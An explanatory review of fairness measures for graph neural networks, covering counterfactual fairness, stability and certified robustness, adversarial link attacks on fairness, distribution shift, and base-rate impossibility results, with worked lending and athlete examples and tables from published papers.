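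Even perfect data may not show whether a model is counterfactually fair. Suppose half the clients in each group have a steady job, and the lender approves exactly those clients, so ΔSP is zero. If group has no effect on anyone's employment, the model is counterfactually fair. But if half the clients could get a steady job only as members of A, and the other half only as members of B, every client's decision would change with their group. The data would look the same in both cases. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random wouldn't distinguish them, because we would see only one of each person's two outcomes.

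This is why Kusner and colleagues describe the equations behind counterfactuals as generally unfalsifiable. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that the usefulness of counterfactual measures depends heavily on whether they are identifiable, that is, whether the data and the causal assumptions together determine their values.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any algorithm that satisfies either counterfactual fairness or demographic parity also satisfies the other, or would after a trivial modification. Silva (2024) replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that for any predictor with demographic parity, an adversary can describe a world that fits the data but in which the predictor is counterfactually unfair. The steady-job example is such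 a world. The case that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity is stronger when there is no confounding, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this implication for its admissions example. If changing a person's group never changes their outcome, and the groups have the same mix of background factors, then the groups' approval rates must match.

Finally, it isn't obvious what it means to change someone's race or gender. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that one has to choose which alternative worlds to consider and how close they should be to the real one. Kusner and colleagues treat such a change as shorthand for several more specific changes, which may be possible individually but not all together. For example, an employer can test the effect of perceived race by changing the names on job applications.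 GEAR's evaluation is harder to interpret, because two of its three versions put the whole network in one group. If people choose friends partly by race, it is unclear whom they would choose in a network where everyone has the same race.

### Tests with known causes

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating data from equations they write themselves. Ma and colleagues generated a network of 2,000 nodes and randomly assigned 40% of them, on average, to one group. A node's group shifted its features, and nodes in the same group were slightly more likely to be linked. Each node's label depended partly on its own group and its neighbours' groups.

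| Model | Accuracy (%) | ΔSP (points) | δCF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.6 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 71.2 | 5.3 | 17.2 |
| FairGNN | 66.8 | 4.2 | 67.8 |
| NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 66.4 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| GEAR | 71.8 | 6.4 | 0.2 |

Dai and Wang's FairGNN trains a GNN to keep a second network from predicting the sensitive attribute. It had the lowest ΔSP and by far the highest δCF, probably because the groups were well mixed. Of all links, 58% were inside a group, against 52% expected by chance, so a model could rely heavily on the neighbours' groups without favouring either group overall. The ΔSP figures are also weak evidence of which model is fairer, because with about 400 test nodes, a classifier that ignored group entirely would have a ΔSP of roughly 4 points on average.

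Most of GEAR's reduction in δCF relative to GraphSAGE seems to come from some part of its design other than the counterfactuals, perhaps the small subgraphs. When Ma and colleagues removed the counterfactuals from training, δCF was still only 1.2%. When they replaced the generator with simple attribute switching, it was 0.6%.

The published equations can't fully describe how the network was made either. They give every pair of nodes at least a 27% chance of a link, which would make more than 500,000 links, but the network has 4,120.

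Nobody knows the true counterfactuals for real records, so the evaluation estimates them with a simple fitted model that shifts each feature by the difference between the group averages. If incomes average 50 in group A and 40 in group B, a client in A with an income of 45 has a counterfactual income of 35. This treats the whole difference between the groups as an effect of group membership, which is correct only if there is no confounding. Ma and colleagues tried other causal models and report generally consistent results.

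### Causally fair node classification

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, ask when network data can identify a causal effect. Standard causal methods assume that the same equations apply to everyone. In a network, however, a client with two contacts combines their influence differently from a client with fifty, so the two clients in effect follow different equations.

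They prove that the effect is identifiable under two conditions. The neighbours' influence must pass through a summary of the neighbourhood, much as it does in a GNN. And the unmeasured factors behind a node's features must be independent of its position in the network. One can then estimate the effect separately for each type of position $c$ and average the results:

$$P(x \mid do(s)) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(x \mid s, c)$$

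The term $do(s)$ sets everyone's attribute to $s$ while keeping the links fixed, unlike in GEAR. The formula also requires that, for every type of position, neighbourhoods made up entirely of one group have a nonzero chance of occurring. For a client with 20 contacts drawn at random from two equal groups, the chance that all 20 belong to a given group is about one in a million, so in practice a model has to extrapolate from mixed neighbourhoods.

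Their method, MPVA, uses a GNN to learn the neighbourhood summary and an autoencoder to generate the altered features. The fairness measure, gCF, is the difference between the approval rate if everyone belonged to one group and the rate if everyone belonged to the other. Because gCF compares averages, it would be zero in the steady-job example even if every client's decision changed.

To get true values for comparison, Dai and colleagues built two semi-synthetic networks from the Credit records, using a randomly initialised GNN to add the influence of neighbours' attributes to each client's features. MPVA estimated the vanilla GCN's gCF as 17.9 and 67.2 points, close to the true values in the table. The comparison model has a penalty on ΔSP.

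| Model and measure (points) | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla GCN, ΔSP | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Vanilla GCN, true gCF | 19.6 | 68.8 |
| Model with parity penalty, ΔSP | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Model with parity penalty, true gCF | 42.2 | 18.7 |
| MPVA, true gCF | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The model with the parity penalty had more than twice the vanilla GCN's causal gap on the first network and about a quarter of it on the second. MPVA nearly eliminated the gap on both networks, but its accuracy was 92.6% on the first and 94.9% on the second, compared with about 97% for the vanilla GCN.

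The test favours MPVA because the data satisfy its two conditions and a GNN generated the neighbours' influence. When Dai and colleagues broke the independence condition, the error in the estimated gCF rose from 0.8 points to 5.9 under a moderate violation and 11.4 under a strong one.

On German, FairGNN had a ΔSP of 0.5 points and a gCF of 82.6, while MPVA had a ΔSP of 11.4 and a gCF of 0.3. Real records have no true gCF values, so MPVA estimated gCF for all the methods, including the one trained to minimise that estimate. Dai and colleagues argue that the independence condition holds because the links come from a separate set of features, but an unmeasured factor such as financial hardship could affect both sets. The German data may also differ from the version in earlier papers. The vanilla GCN's accuracy was 97.6%, while Agarwal and colleagues' GCN had an AUC of 74%, and a gap that large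 suggests different preprocessing or a feature that reveals the label.

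## Robustness measures: does fairness survive changes to the graph?

The measures so far evaluate a model on one fixed set of records and links. But a lender's files contain errors, clients gain and lose contacts, and a bank may train a model in one region and use it in another. Papers on fair graph learning use "robustness" for three properties: individual predictions that remain stable under small changes to the data, a fairness score that remains stable when the links change, and fairness that carries over to another graph or a later date. A model can have any one of these without the others.

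### Stability of predictions

Agarwal and colleagues, who introduced the flip rate, call a model stable if a small change in a node's data causes at most a proportionate change in its representation. Write $b_u$ for the data on node $u$, meaning its features followed by a list of ones and zeros that shows its links. If $\tilde{u}$ is a slightly altered version of the node, with data $\tilde{b}_u$, then stability requires

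$$\|\text{ENC}(\tilde{u}) - \text{ENC}(u)\| \le L\,\|\tilde{b}_u - b_u\|$$

where ENC gives the representation and $L$ is a constant. This is the Lipschitz condition from individual fairness, applied to two versions of one person instead of two people.

Their instability score is the share of test nodes whose predicted label changes under random feature noise. It is narrower than the definition because it doesn't test changes to the links. It also depends on the amount of noise and on how many nodes have predicted probabilities near the cut-off. Noise that typically moves a probability by 0.02 may reverse the decision for a client at 0.51, but not for one at 0.90.

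The inequality relates to counterfactual fairness because switching a yes-or-no sensitive attribute changes $b_u$ by exactly 1, which limits the effect on the representation to $L$. NIFTY, their training method, rescales the weights on a node's own features so that $L$ is 1. However, their definition of counterfactual fairness requires no change, and a change of up to 1 may move a client across the cut-off. The proof also leaves out the neighbours' contribution, on the grounds that training removes each link with a probability of only 0.001. That contribution may not be small for a client who loses a link, and NIFTY doesn't rescale the weights on neighbours.

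In practice, a model can do well on one of stability and group fairness and badly on the other. JK in the table is the Jumping Knowledge network, a GNN that combines the outputs of several layers.

| Model and dataset | Instability (%) | Flip rate (%) | ΔSP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JK on Credit | 4.5 | 6.0 | 12.7 |
| NIFTY with JK on Credit | 0.3 | 0.02 | 11.8 |
| GraphSAGE on Recidivism | 41.2 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
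| NIFTY with GraphSAGE on Recidivism | 25.7 | 0.5 | 6.4 |

Perturbing the input hardly ever changed the decisions of NIFTY with JK on Credit, but its approval rates differed between groups by almost 12 points (ΔSP). GraphSAGE on Recidivism changed two fifths of its decisions but had the smallest ΔSP of any model in the paper. These are the extreme cases; averaged over three datasets and five GNNs, NIFTY reduced instability by 61% and ΔSP by 44%.

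### Is stability a kind of fairness?

There is a reasonable case for treating robustness as part of fairness. A client who loses a loan because of a rounding error has a legitimate complaint, and a model that reacts to such errors will treat nearly identical people differently, which individual fairness forbids.

Suppose a lender approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. Noise in the other features changes none of the decisions, so the instability score is zero, while ΔSP and the flip rate are at their maximum. The client's complaint about the rounding error is about arbitrariness, and it would be just as strong if such errors affected every group equally. "Reliability" seems a better word than "fairness" for what the instability score measures, and Agarwal and colleagues distinguish "fair" from "stable".

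Instability becomes a question of group fairness when it affects one group more than another. If noise reverses 10 of 100 decisions in group B and none of 100 in group A, the overall score is 5%, which looks harmless. Reporting the score for each group would reveal the difference.

### When the links change

A fairness score can also change while accuracy stays the same. In the earlier example of 200 former clients, the GNN approved 34 of the 100 clients in group B, of whom 28 had repaid. Suppose new links make it refuse five of those repayers and five of the six defaulters it had approved. ΔSP rises from 26 points to 36 and ΔEO from 10 to 22.5, but accuracy is still 79%, because wrongly refusing five repayers is offset by correctly refusing five defaulters.

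In *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022) added links chosen to widen the parity gap, then trained models on the altered graphs. On Pokec-z, adding 10% more links raised a GCN's parity gap to about 20 points with little effect on accuracy. Random links had little effect on the gap, as did attacks designed to reduce accuracy. FairGNN and NIFTY were also vulnerable, even though NIFTY is trained to be stable under random changes. Resistance to random changes is therefore weak evidence of how fair a model will remain in the worst case.

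Hussain and colleagues point out that even without an attacker, a network's ordinary growth could follow a pattern similar to the worst case. In their experiments, some links between groups made an existing disadvantage worse, contrary to the assumption in some earlier work that such links promote fairness.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) changed the test graph but not the trained models. They altered at most 5% of the links on Facebook and Pokec, and 1% on Credit. The EDITS method in the table removes bias from the graph data before training.

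| Model and dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | ΔSP before (points) | ΔSP after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity penalty, Facebook | 80.4 | 81.0 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| Parity penalty, Pokec | 66.8 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Parity penalty, Credit | 71.6 | 71.3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| FairGNN, Facebook | 79.9 | 79.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| EDITS, Facebook | 79.3 | 78.2 | 0.3 | 5.6 |

The results for the parity penalty are the clearest. FairGNN's increase is smaller than the spread between its three runs, which was about two points. For EDITS, random link changes alone raised ΔSP to 4.7, so most of its increase didn't require choosing links deliberately. Facebook is also a small network. If a test set has 150 people in each group, six changed decisions in one group can move ΔSP by four points.

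Another problem is that ΔSP is an absolute value, so it does not show which group has the advantage. For a vanilla GCN on Pokec, the altered links reduced ΔSP from 7.1 to 5.1 points, and links chosen by Hussain and colleagues' method reduced it to 1.6. The model may have become fairer, or the advantage may have been shifting from one group to the other. If group A's approval rate goes from 7 points above group B's to 2 points below it, ΔSP falls from 7 to 2, even though the rates have moved by 9 points relative to each other. Hussain and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting signed differences.

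### What a certificate guarantees

Tests like these cover only the changes someone tried. In *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose ELEGANT, which is designed to cover every change up to a given size. It works on a GNN that has already been trained.

1. The user chooses a bias measure such as ΔSP, a threshold $\eta$, a set of test nodes, and the vulnerable nodes whose data someone might alter. In the experiments these were 5% of nodes on German and 1% on the other datasets.
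2. ELEGANT randomly changes the vulnerable nodes' links in 200 ways. For each way, it adds random noise to their features 150 times, which makes 30,000 noisy graphs.
3. The GNN makes predictions on each noisy graph, and ELEGANT checks whether the bias is below $\eta$.
4. For one pattern of links, let $p$ be the probability that a noisy graph passes this check. If $p$ is above one half, a majority will still pass after any change to the features of size up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.
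5. The smallest of these limits over the sampled link patterns becomes the feature budget. A similar calculation gives the link budget, the number of links that someone could add or remove.
6. From the link patterns that pass, ELEGANT outputs the set of predictions with the least bias.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the feature budget is 0.64. This budget limits the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so one large change to one client's file could use it up.

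The guarantee applies to this noisy procedure, not to the original GNN's predictions. It is also statistical, because ELEGANT estimates $p$ from samples and uses a cautious lower estimate at a chosen confidence level. The experiments used a level of only 70%, which Dong and colleagues say shows trends more clearly when limited computing power restricts the number of samples. They also prove that if $k$ sets of predictions qualify, the chance that the chosen one exceeds $\eta$ is below $0.5^k$, or less than 0.1% for ten sets. This bound assumes that the sets are independent and that the estimates behind them are correct.

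A certificate can allow a large bias. Dong and colleagues set the bias limit $\eta$ at 25% above the vanilla model's bias. On German, the vanilla GCN had a ΔSP of 37.4 points, so the certificate guaranteed only a gap below about 47. They measured a gap of 3.5 points under ELEGANT, partly because its last step picks the least biased predictions.

The budgets can be tiny as well. On the Credit dataset, no certificate for a GCN covered more than eight links, and Dong and colleagues list the graph as having 1.4 million. Changing 1% of the links, as Zhang and colleagues did, would mean more than 14,000 changes by that count. ELEGANT certified the GCN on 93% to 96% of the test sets, depending on the dataset, but each test set contained 90% of the available nodes, so the sets overlapped heavily.

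The certificate also covers only the chosen measure. When Dong and colleagues certified ΔSP for GraphSAGE on Recidivism, ΔSP fell from 9.4 points to 6.4, but ΔEO rose from 3.7 to 7.0. The two measures also diverged under attack. On German, when the limit on changed links rose from one to eight and much larger feature changes were allowed, FairGNN's ΔSP barely moved, from 16.4 points to 16.9, but its ΔEO rose from 6.0 to 23.8. Certifying ΔEO is harder in real use because the calculation needs the true labels, and a lender doesn't yet know which new clients will repay. The attack experiments used a vanilla GCN's predictions in place of those labels.

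### Fairness on a different graph

All these tests make limited changes to one graph. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts*, changed the whole graph between training and testing. They split Recidivism into densely linked communities, trained models on one and tested them on four others. One of the models, FairVGNN, hides features that reveal the sensitive attribute. Their own method, FatraGNN, adds artificial training graphs in which the groups are easier to tell apart.

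| ΔSP on test community (points) | GCN | FairVGNN | FatraGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 4.6 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| B2 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| B3 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| B4 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

The same trained GCN's gap was almost three times as large on B3 as on B4. FairVGNN was fairer than the GCN on B2 and B3 but less fair on B1 and B4, so which model looked fairer depended on the community. The move to a new graph may not explain all of this variation, since the groups' base rates could also differ between communities. Comparing with a model trained on B3 would help separate these two effects. Because Recidivism links defendants with similar records, its communities are clusters of similar cases, and testing a model across them is not the same as moving it to another court or state.

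Some of the published figures also look wrong. The unrounded mean for FatraGNN on B2 is 0.15 points over five runs, with a spread of 0.79, but five gaps with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.34 if none of them is negative. Either there is a mistake or positive and negative gaps cancelled out in the average. NIFTY's four results all end in .21 and have the same spread, which is very unlikely for separate tests.

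Li and colleagues also identify two properties of a graph that affect bias. One is how far the groups' average features differ. The other is imbalance, the difference between the shares of a node's neighbourhood (including the node itself) that belong to its own group and to the other group. A node with three of its four neighbours in its own group has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, an imbalance of 0.6. So does a node with all four neighbours in the other group. Very low sensitive homophily can therefore make the groups as easy to distinguish as high homophily does. When Li and colleagues altered the links of two communities to vary the imbalance, most models had the lowest ΔEO when neighbourhoods were nearly balanced. (Their ΔEO is the average of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates, which would be 15 points for the lender's 200 clients.)

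Li and colleagues then derive an upper limit on how much ΔEO can rise between the training graph and a new one. The limit is a constant times the sum of four distances, one for each combination of label and group. Each is the largest distance between the representation of any new node in that combination and its nearest counterpart in the training graph. A single unusual client can make the limit too large to be useful, and they say they were looking for conditions that ensure fairness, not a tight limit.

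### Fairness at a later date

There is less evidence about whether fairness survives as a graph changes over time. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* lists changes in a graph's size, structure, features and balance of labels as causes of declining performance in almost every field it covers, but it doesn't measure fairness. Luo and colleagues argue that retraining a static model at each time step doesn't properly address the bias that changing links introduce. They call FairDGE the first method for changing graphs that aims at fairness between well and poorly connected nodes. *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* (2025) lists continuous monitoring of fairness as future work.

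A model that recommends contacts changes the graph later used to evaluate it, because some of its suggestions become links. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* treats each link as a dated event and sorts links by the groups of their two members, to separate the model's effect from people's own choices. Its framework keeps the set of members fixed, so it doesn't cover newcomers.

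## Why measures disagree about the same model

Some disagreements between fairness measures follow from arithmetic, so any accurate model would produce them on the same data. Others depend on the dataset or arise because developers trained a model to improve one measure and ignored the rest.

### What unequal base rates force

*Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sport, a graph whose nodes are 3,508 professional athletes on Twitter. The task is to predict whether an athlete plays baseball or basketball, and the sensitive attribute is race.

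| Group | Baseball | Basketball | Base rate for baseball (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,627 | 136 | 92.3 |
| Black | 118 | 1,627 | 6.8 |

A classifier that gets every athlete right finds all the baseball players in both groups, so its ΔEO is 0. But it labels 92.3% of white athletes and 6.8% of black athletes as baseball players, so its ΔSP is 85.5 points.

Now suppose we insist on a ΔSP of zero, so the classifier has to label the same share $r$ of each group as baseball players. In a group with base rate $p$, at least a share $|r-p|$ of the predictions must then be wrong, because the classifier picks either too many baseball players or too few. If $w_W$ and $w_B$ are the groups' shares of all athletes, then

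$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - w_W|r-p_W| - w_B|r-p_B|$$

The best choice of $r$ is the base rate of the larger group, here the white athletes, because all the errors then fall in the smaller group. That gives a maximum of $1 - 0.497 \times 0.855$, or 57.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

At this maximum, the classifier is right about every white athlete and every black baseball player, but it labels 92% of black basketball players as baseball players. Giving both groups the same error rate instead would barely reduce accuracy but would raise ΔEO above zero.

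| Classifier for Sport | Accuracy (%) | ΔSP | ΔEO | ΔUtility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100 | 85.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels 92.3% of each group as baseball players | 57.5 | 0 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Labels 49.5% of each group as baseball players | 57.2 | 0 | 46.3 | 0 |

So ΔSP and ΔEO can both be zero on this graph, but only in a classifier that is barely better than chance. Equalized odds makes the conflict sharper. If both groups have a true positive rate of $T$ and a false positive rate of $F$, a group with base rate $p$ has a positive rate of $pT+(1-p)F$, and therefore

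$$\Delta_{SP} = |p_W - p_B| \cdot |T - F|$$

With unequal base rates, this is zero only if $T=F$, which means that the predictions carry no information about the label.

The same reasoning gives the smallest ΔSP possible at a given accuracy. This minimum is 85.5 points minus the ratio of the error rate to the smaller group's share. The table compares it with the results of Qian and colleagues, assuming that the test set has the same make-up as the whole graph.

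| Model on Sport | Accuracy (%) | Smallest possible ΔSP | Actual ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.16 | 75.8 | 81.13 | 3.46 |
| FairGNN | 94.53 | 74.5 | 78.49 | 2.21 |
| NIFTY | 88.95 | 63.3 | 70.21 | 4.12 |
| MLP | 66.92 | 19.0 | 30.44 | 9.00 |

The GCN looks extremely unfair by ΔSP and quite fair by ΔEO, and no debiasing method could lower its ΔSP by more than about five points without losing accuracy. The MLP has by far the smallest ΔSP, largely because it misclassifies a third of the athletes, and it has the largest ΔEO. The smaller differences in ΔEO don't mean much, because even a test set with half of all the athletes would include only about 59 black baseball players, and one changed prediction among them would move ΔEO by 1.7 points.

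Sport is an extreme case. The next table applies the same calculation to other graphs, using counts from Qian and colleagues. In Occupation, their other Twitter graph, the task is to classify users as computer scientists or psychologists, and the sensitive attribute is gender.

| Graph | Base rates (%) | ΔSP with no errors | Highest accuracy with ΔSP of 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 92.3 and 6.8 | 85.5 | 57.5 |
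| Occupation | 49.2 and 15.7 | 33.5 | 83.4 |
| German | 72.3 and 64.8 | 7.5 | 97.7 |
| Recidivism | 41.4 and 33.9 | 7.5 | 96.3 |
| Credit | 78.4 and 72.8 | 5.6 | 99.5 |

On the three older graphs, a model with a ΔSP of zero could be more accurate than every model in the 2024 benchmark by Dong and colleagues. Their vanilla GNN had a ΔSP of 32.4 points on German, more than four times the 7.5 points of a perfect classifier. Reducing it to 7.5 need not lower accuracy or raise ΔEO.

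### Calibration and error rates

Unequal base rates also cause a conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions across groups. This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

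Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups. In any group, the base rate $p$, the PPV and the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) satisfy

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

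Among the lender's 200 former clients, 60% of group A repaid. The PPV and TPR for that group were both 80%, so its FPR was $1.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.8$, or 30%. Only 40% of group B repaid, so with the same PPV and TPR, its FPR would have to be 13%. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and TPRs, the FPR would have to be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones.

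Even when base rates differ, a classifier with no false positives can satisfy predictive parity and have equal error rates. Its PPV is 100% and its FPR is zero in both groups, and its false negative rates can be equal even if it misses many positives.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem, that a model's scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration within groups. For example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group should have a positive label. The other two are balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class, which require people with the same true label to have the same average score in both groups.

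The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $p$. If $y$ is the average score of people with positive labels and $x$ that of people with negative labels, then $py + (1-p)x = p$, or

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

Balance requires the same $x$ and $y$ in both groups. If the base rates differ, the two groups' equations have only one common solution, $y=1$ and $x=0$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, a model can satisfy all the conditions by giving each person the base rate as a score, but those scores don't distinguish one person from another.

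Allowing small violations doesn't remove the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. How close the model can come depends on the data. On Recidivism, if a calibrated model gave people with positive labels an average score of 0.7 in both groups, the averages for people with negative labels would be 0.21 and 0.15, a difference many users might accept. On Sport, even a calibrated model that gave baseball players in both groups an average of 0.95 would give white basketball players an average of 0.60 and black ones 0.004.

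Calibration conflicts with parity too. A calibrated model's average score for each group equals that group's base rate, so the groups' averages on Sport differ by 85.5 points however good the model is. Kleinberg and colleagues say that parity is also inconsistent with the two balance conditions together when base rates differ, but a model that gives everyone the same score satisfies all three.

The theorems matter to a lender who wants to read a score as a probability. They explain little about the disagreements in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, because it doesn't measure calibration or predictive parity.

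### How often the measures move together

The benchmark compares a vanilla GNN with three methods designed for individual fairness. InFoRM reduces the weighted sum of differences between similar nodes (the Lipschitz bias), REDRESS aligns rankings, which raises NDCG@10, and GUIDE equalises individual fairness across groups. Excluding runs that ran out of memory, the benchmark gives 18 comparisons of a method with the vanilla GNN on the same graph. If two measures measured the same thing, they would usually improve or worsen together.

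| Pair of measures | Both improved or both worsened |
|---|---|
| ΔSP and ΔEO | 17 of 18 |
| ΔSP and Lipschitz bias | 14 of 18 |
| Lipschitz bias and NDCG@10 | 10 of 18 |
| ΔSP and NDCG@10 | 8 of 18 |
| ΔSP and ΔUtility | 6 of 18 |

These counts are rough, since they include changes smaller than the spread between runs, and the comparisons share methods and baselines. ΔSP and ΔEO nearly always agreed about whether a method had helped. The exception was GUIDE on Pokec-n, where ΔSP fell from 14.3 points to 13.2 and ΔEO rose from 17.5 to 20.5. The two measures of individual fairness agreed only about as often as expected by chance.

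ΔUtility often moved in the opposite direction to ΔSP, including with methods designed for group fairness. On German, FairVGNN reduced ΔSP from 32.4 points to 3.1 and ΔEO from 23.4 to 1.8, but ΔUtility rose from 2.9 to 17.1. Base rates can't explain all of that rise. By the calculation used for Sport, the most accurate classifier with a ΔSP of zero would have a ΔUtility of only 7.5 on German, and equal error rates would remove even that. A more likely reason is that none of these methods explicitly optimises ΔUtility, as Dong and colleagues point out. On Recidivism, however, EDITS lowered all three gaps.

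### One method, opposite effects

REDRESS raised NDCG@10 on every graph it could run on, but its effect on the other measures varied.

| Graph | NDCG@10 (%), vanilla | NDCG@10 (%), REDRESS | Lipschitz bias, vanilla | Lipschitz bias, REDRESS | ΔSP, vanilla | ΔSP, REDRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 37.01 | 48.53 | 5,500 | 190,000 | 14.27 | 23.75 |
| Pokec-z | 44.56 | 54.30 | 2,500,000 | 200,000 | 10.19 | 16.35 |
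| German | 31.42 | 42.82 | 3,600 | 7,000 | 32.97 | 42.28 |
| Credit | 39.01 | 42.74 | 13,000 | 12,000 | 20.51 | 10.84 |
| Recidivism | 15.31 | 25.30 | 12,000,000 | 26,000 | 8.56 | 2.01 |

On Pokec-n, REDRESS has the best NDCG@10 of the four models and by far the worst Lipschitz bias. This conflict isn't inevitable under the metrics' definitions, because shrinking all of REDRESS's outputs could bring its Lipschitz bias below the vanilla model's without changing the rankings.

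The contrast between the two Pokec samples is also less meaningful than it looks, because it comes from the vanilla model's totals. REDRESS seems to make individual fairness 35 times worse on Pokec-n and 12 times better on Pokec-z, but its own totals are almost equal, at 190,000 and 200,000.

NDCG@10 and ΔSP don't have to conflict either, since REDRESS raised ΔSP on three graphs and lowered it on two. Whether ΔSP rises or falls can depend on the data, as a lending example shows. A lender that treats closely matched clients alike will approve groups A and B at the same rate if every client in A has a close match in B. If all the close matches are within groups, the same lender could approve everyone in A and no one in B.

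The benchmark doesn't test whether this explains the results for REDRESS. On Recidivism, ΔSP may also be low because the model predicts reoffending less well and so reproduces less of the difference in base rates. AUC fell from 82.5% to 69.5%, and the new ΔSP of 2 points is well below the 7.5 that a perfect classifier would have. But a lower AUC doesn't always come with a lower ΔSP. On Pokec-z, AUC fell from 66.5% to 62.3% and ΔSP rose.

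InFoRM reduced Lipschitz bias, a measure of individual fairness, on both AMiner-S and Credit, but it improved ΔSP, a measure of group fairness, only on AMiner-S. On AMiner-S, a network of research co-authors, Lipschitz bias fell from 2.2 million to 9,700 and ΔSP from 7.2 points to 1.5, but NDCG@10 fell from 43.7% to 38.9%. On Credit, Lipschitz bias fell from 13,000 to 52 while ΔSP rose from 20.5 points to 26.0. A developer who tested InFoRM on only one of these graphs could conclude that improving individual fairness helps group fairness or that it harms it, depending on the graph.

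### Do group and individual fairness conflict in principle?

*GRAPHGINI* (Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical conflict. A university wants to admit students on merit, but one group has lower test scores because of past differences in educational resources. Suppose four applicants from group A have scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80, and four from group B have 40, 50, 60 and 70. With a pass mark of 65, the university admits half of A and a quarter of B. It can achieve parity by lowering the mark to 55 for B, but then it admits an applicant from B with a score of 60 and rejects one from A with the same score.

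Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, replies that such conflicts come from applying the measures bluntly, and that the principles behind them are compatible. In the university example, suppose worse schools lower each B applicant's score by ten points, so that a 60 from B represents the same ability as a 70 from A. If applicants with equal ability count as similar, the separate pass marks treat similar applicants alike. The single mark is then individually unfair, because it admits an applicant from A with 70 and rejects an equally able applicant from B with 60.

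In a passage quoted in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Binns connects the two kinds of measure through luck egalitarianism, the view that people shouldn't be worse off because of bad luck. Removing luck from decisions implies treating people consistently, so one principle can support both kinds. The guide concludes that the two ideas are "actually the same", but in the passage Binns claims only that they don't conflict in principle.

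The boundary between the families is also less clear than their names suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that their balance conditions compare groups but also reflect the idea of treating similar people similarly, where two people are similar if they have the same true label. Equal opportunity also compares people with the same true label, in this case clients who repaid.

Binns's argument is a good answer to the claim that the two kinds of fairness rest on incompatible values, but it doesn't make the scores agree. Once a benchmark has fixed its similarity matrix, the university's separate pass marks will score well on ΔSP and badly on individual fairness, or the reverse. Common ways of building the matrix also rule out Binns's reconciliation. Sirohi and colleagues, for example, compute similarity without the sensitive attribute, so they can't give applicants from B the ten extra points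 unless another feature records the difference in schooling.

### Methods that aim at both

FairGI, the method in *Bridging the Fairness Divide*, avoids the conflict by comparing individuals only with members of their own group. For each group, it adds up the squared differences between similar members' outputs, weighted by similarity, and divides by the number of similar pairs. Training penalises this quantity for both groups, along with differences that would raise ΔSP and ΔEO. MaxIG, the paper's measure of success, is this quantity for the worse-off group.

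This makes the goals compatible by dropping the comparisons on which they conflict. With the university's separate pass marks, MaxIG doesn't count the different decisions given to applicants with a 60, because those applicants are in different groups. It also leaves out every comparison between a woman and an equally qualified man, which is the most direct way to detect discrimination.

The experiments do include a bias score over all pairs, which the table calls individual bias.

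| Model | ΔSP, Credit | Individual bias, Credit | ΔSP, NBA | Individual bias, NBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 14.6 | 39.1 | 17.1 | 17.9 |
| InFoRM | 14.8 | 33.6 | 16.6 | 18.8 |
| GUIDE | 13.9 | 1.9 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| FairGNN | 3.9 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| FairGI | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

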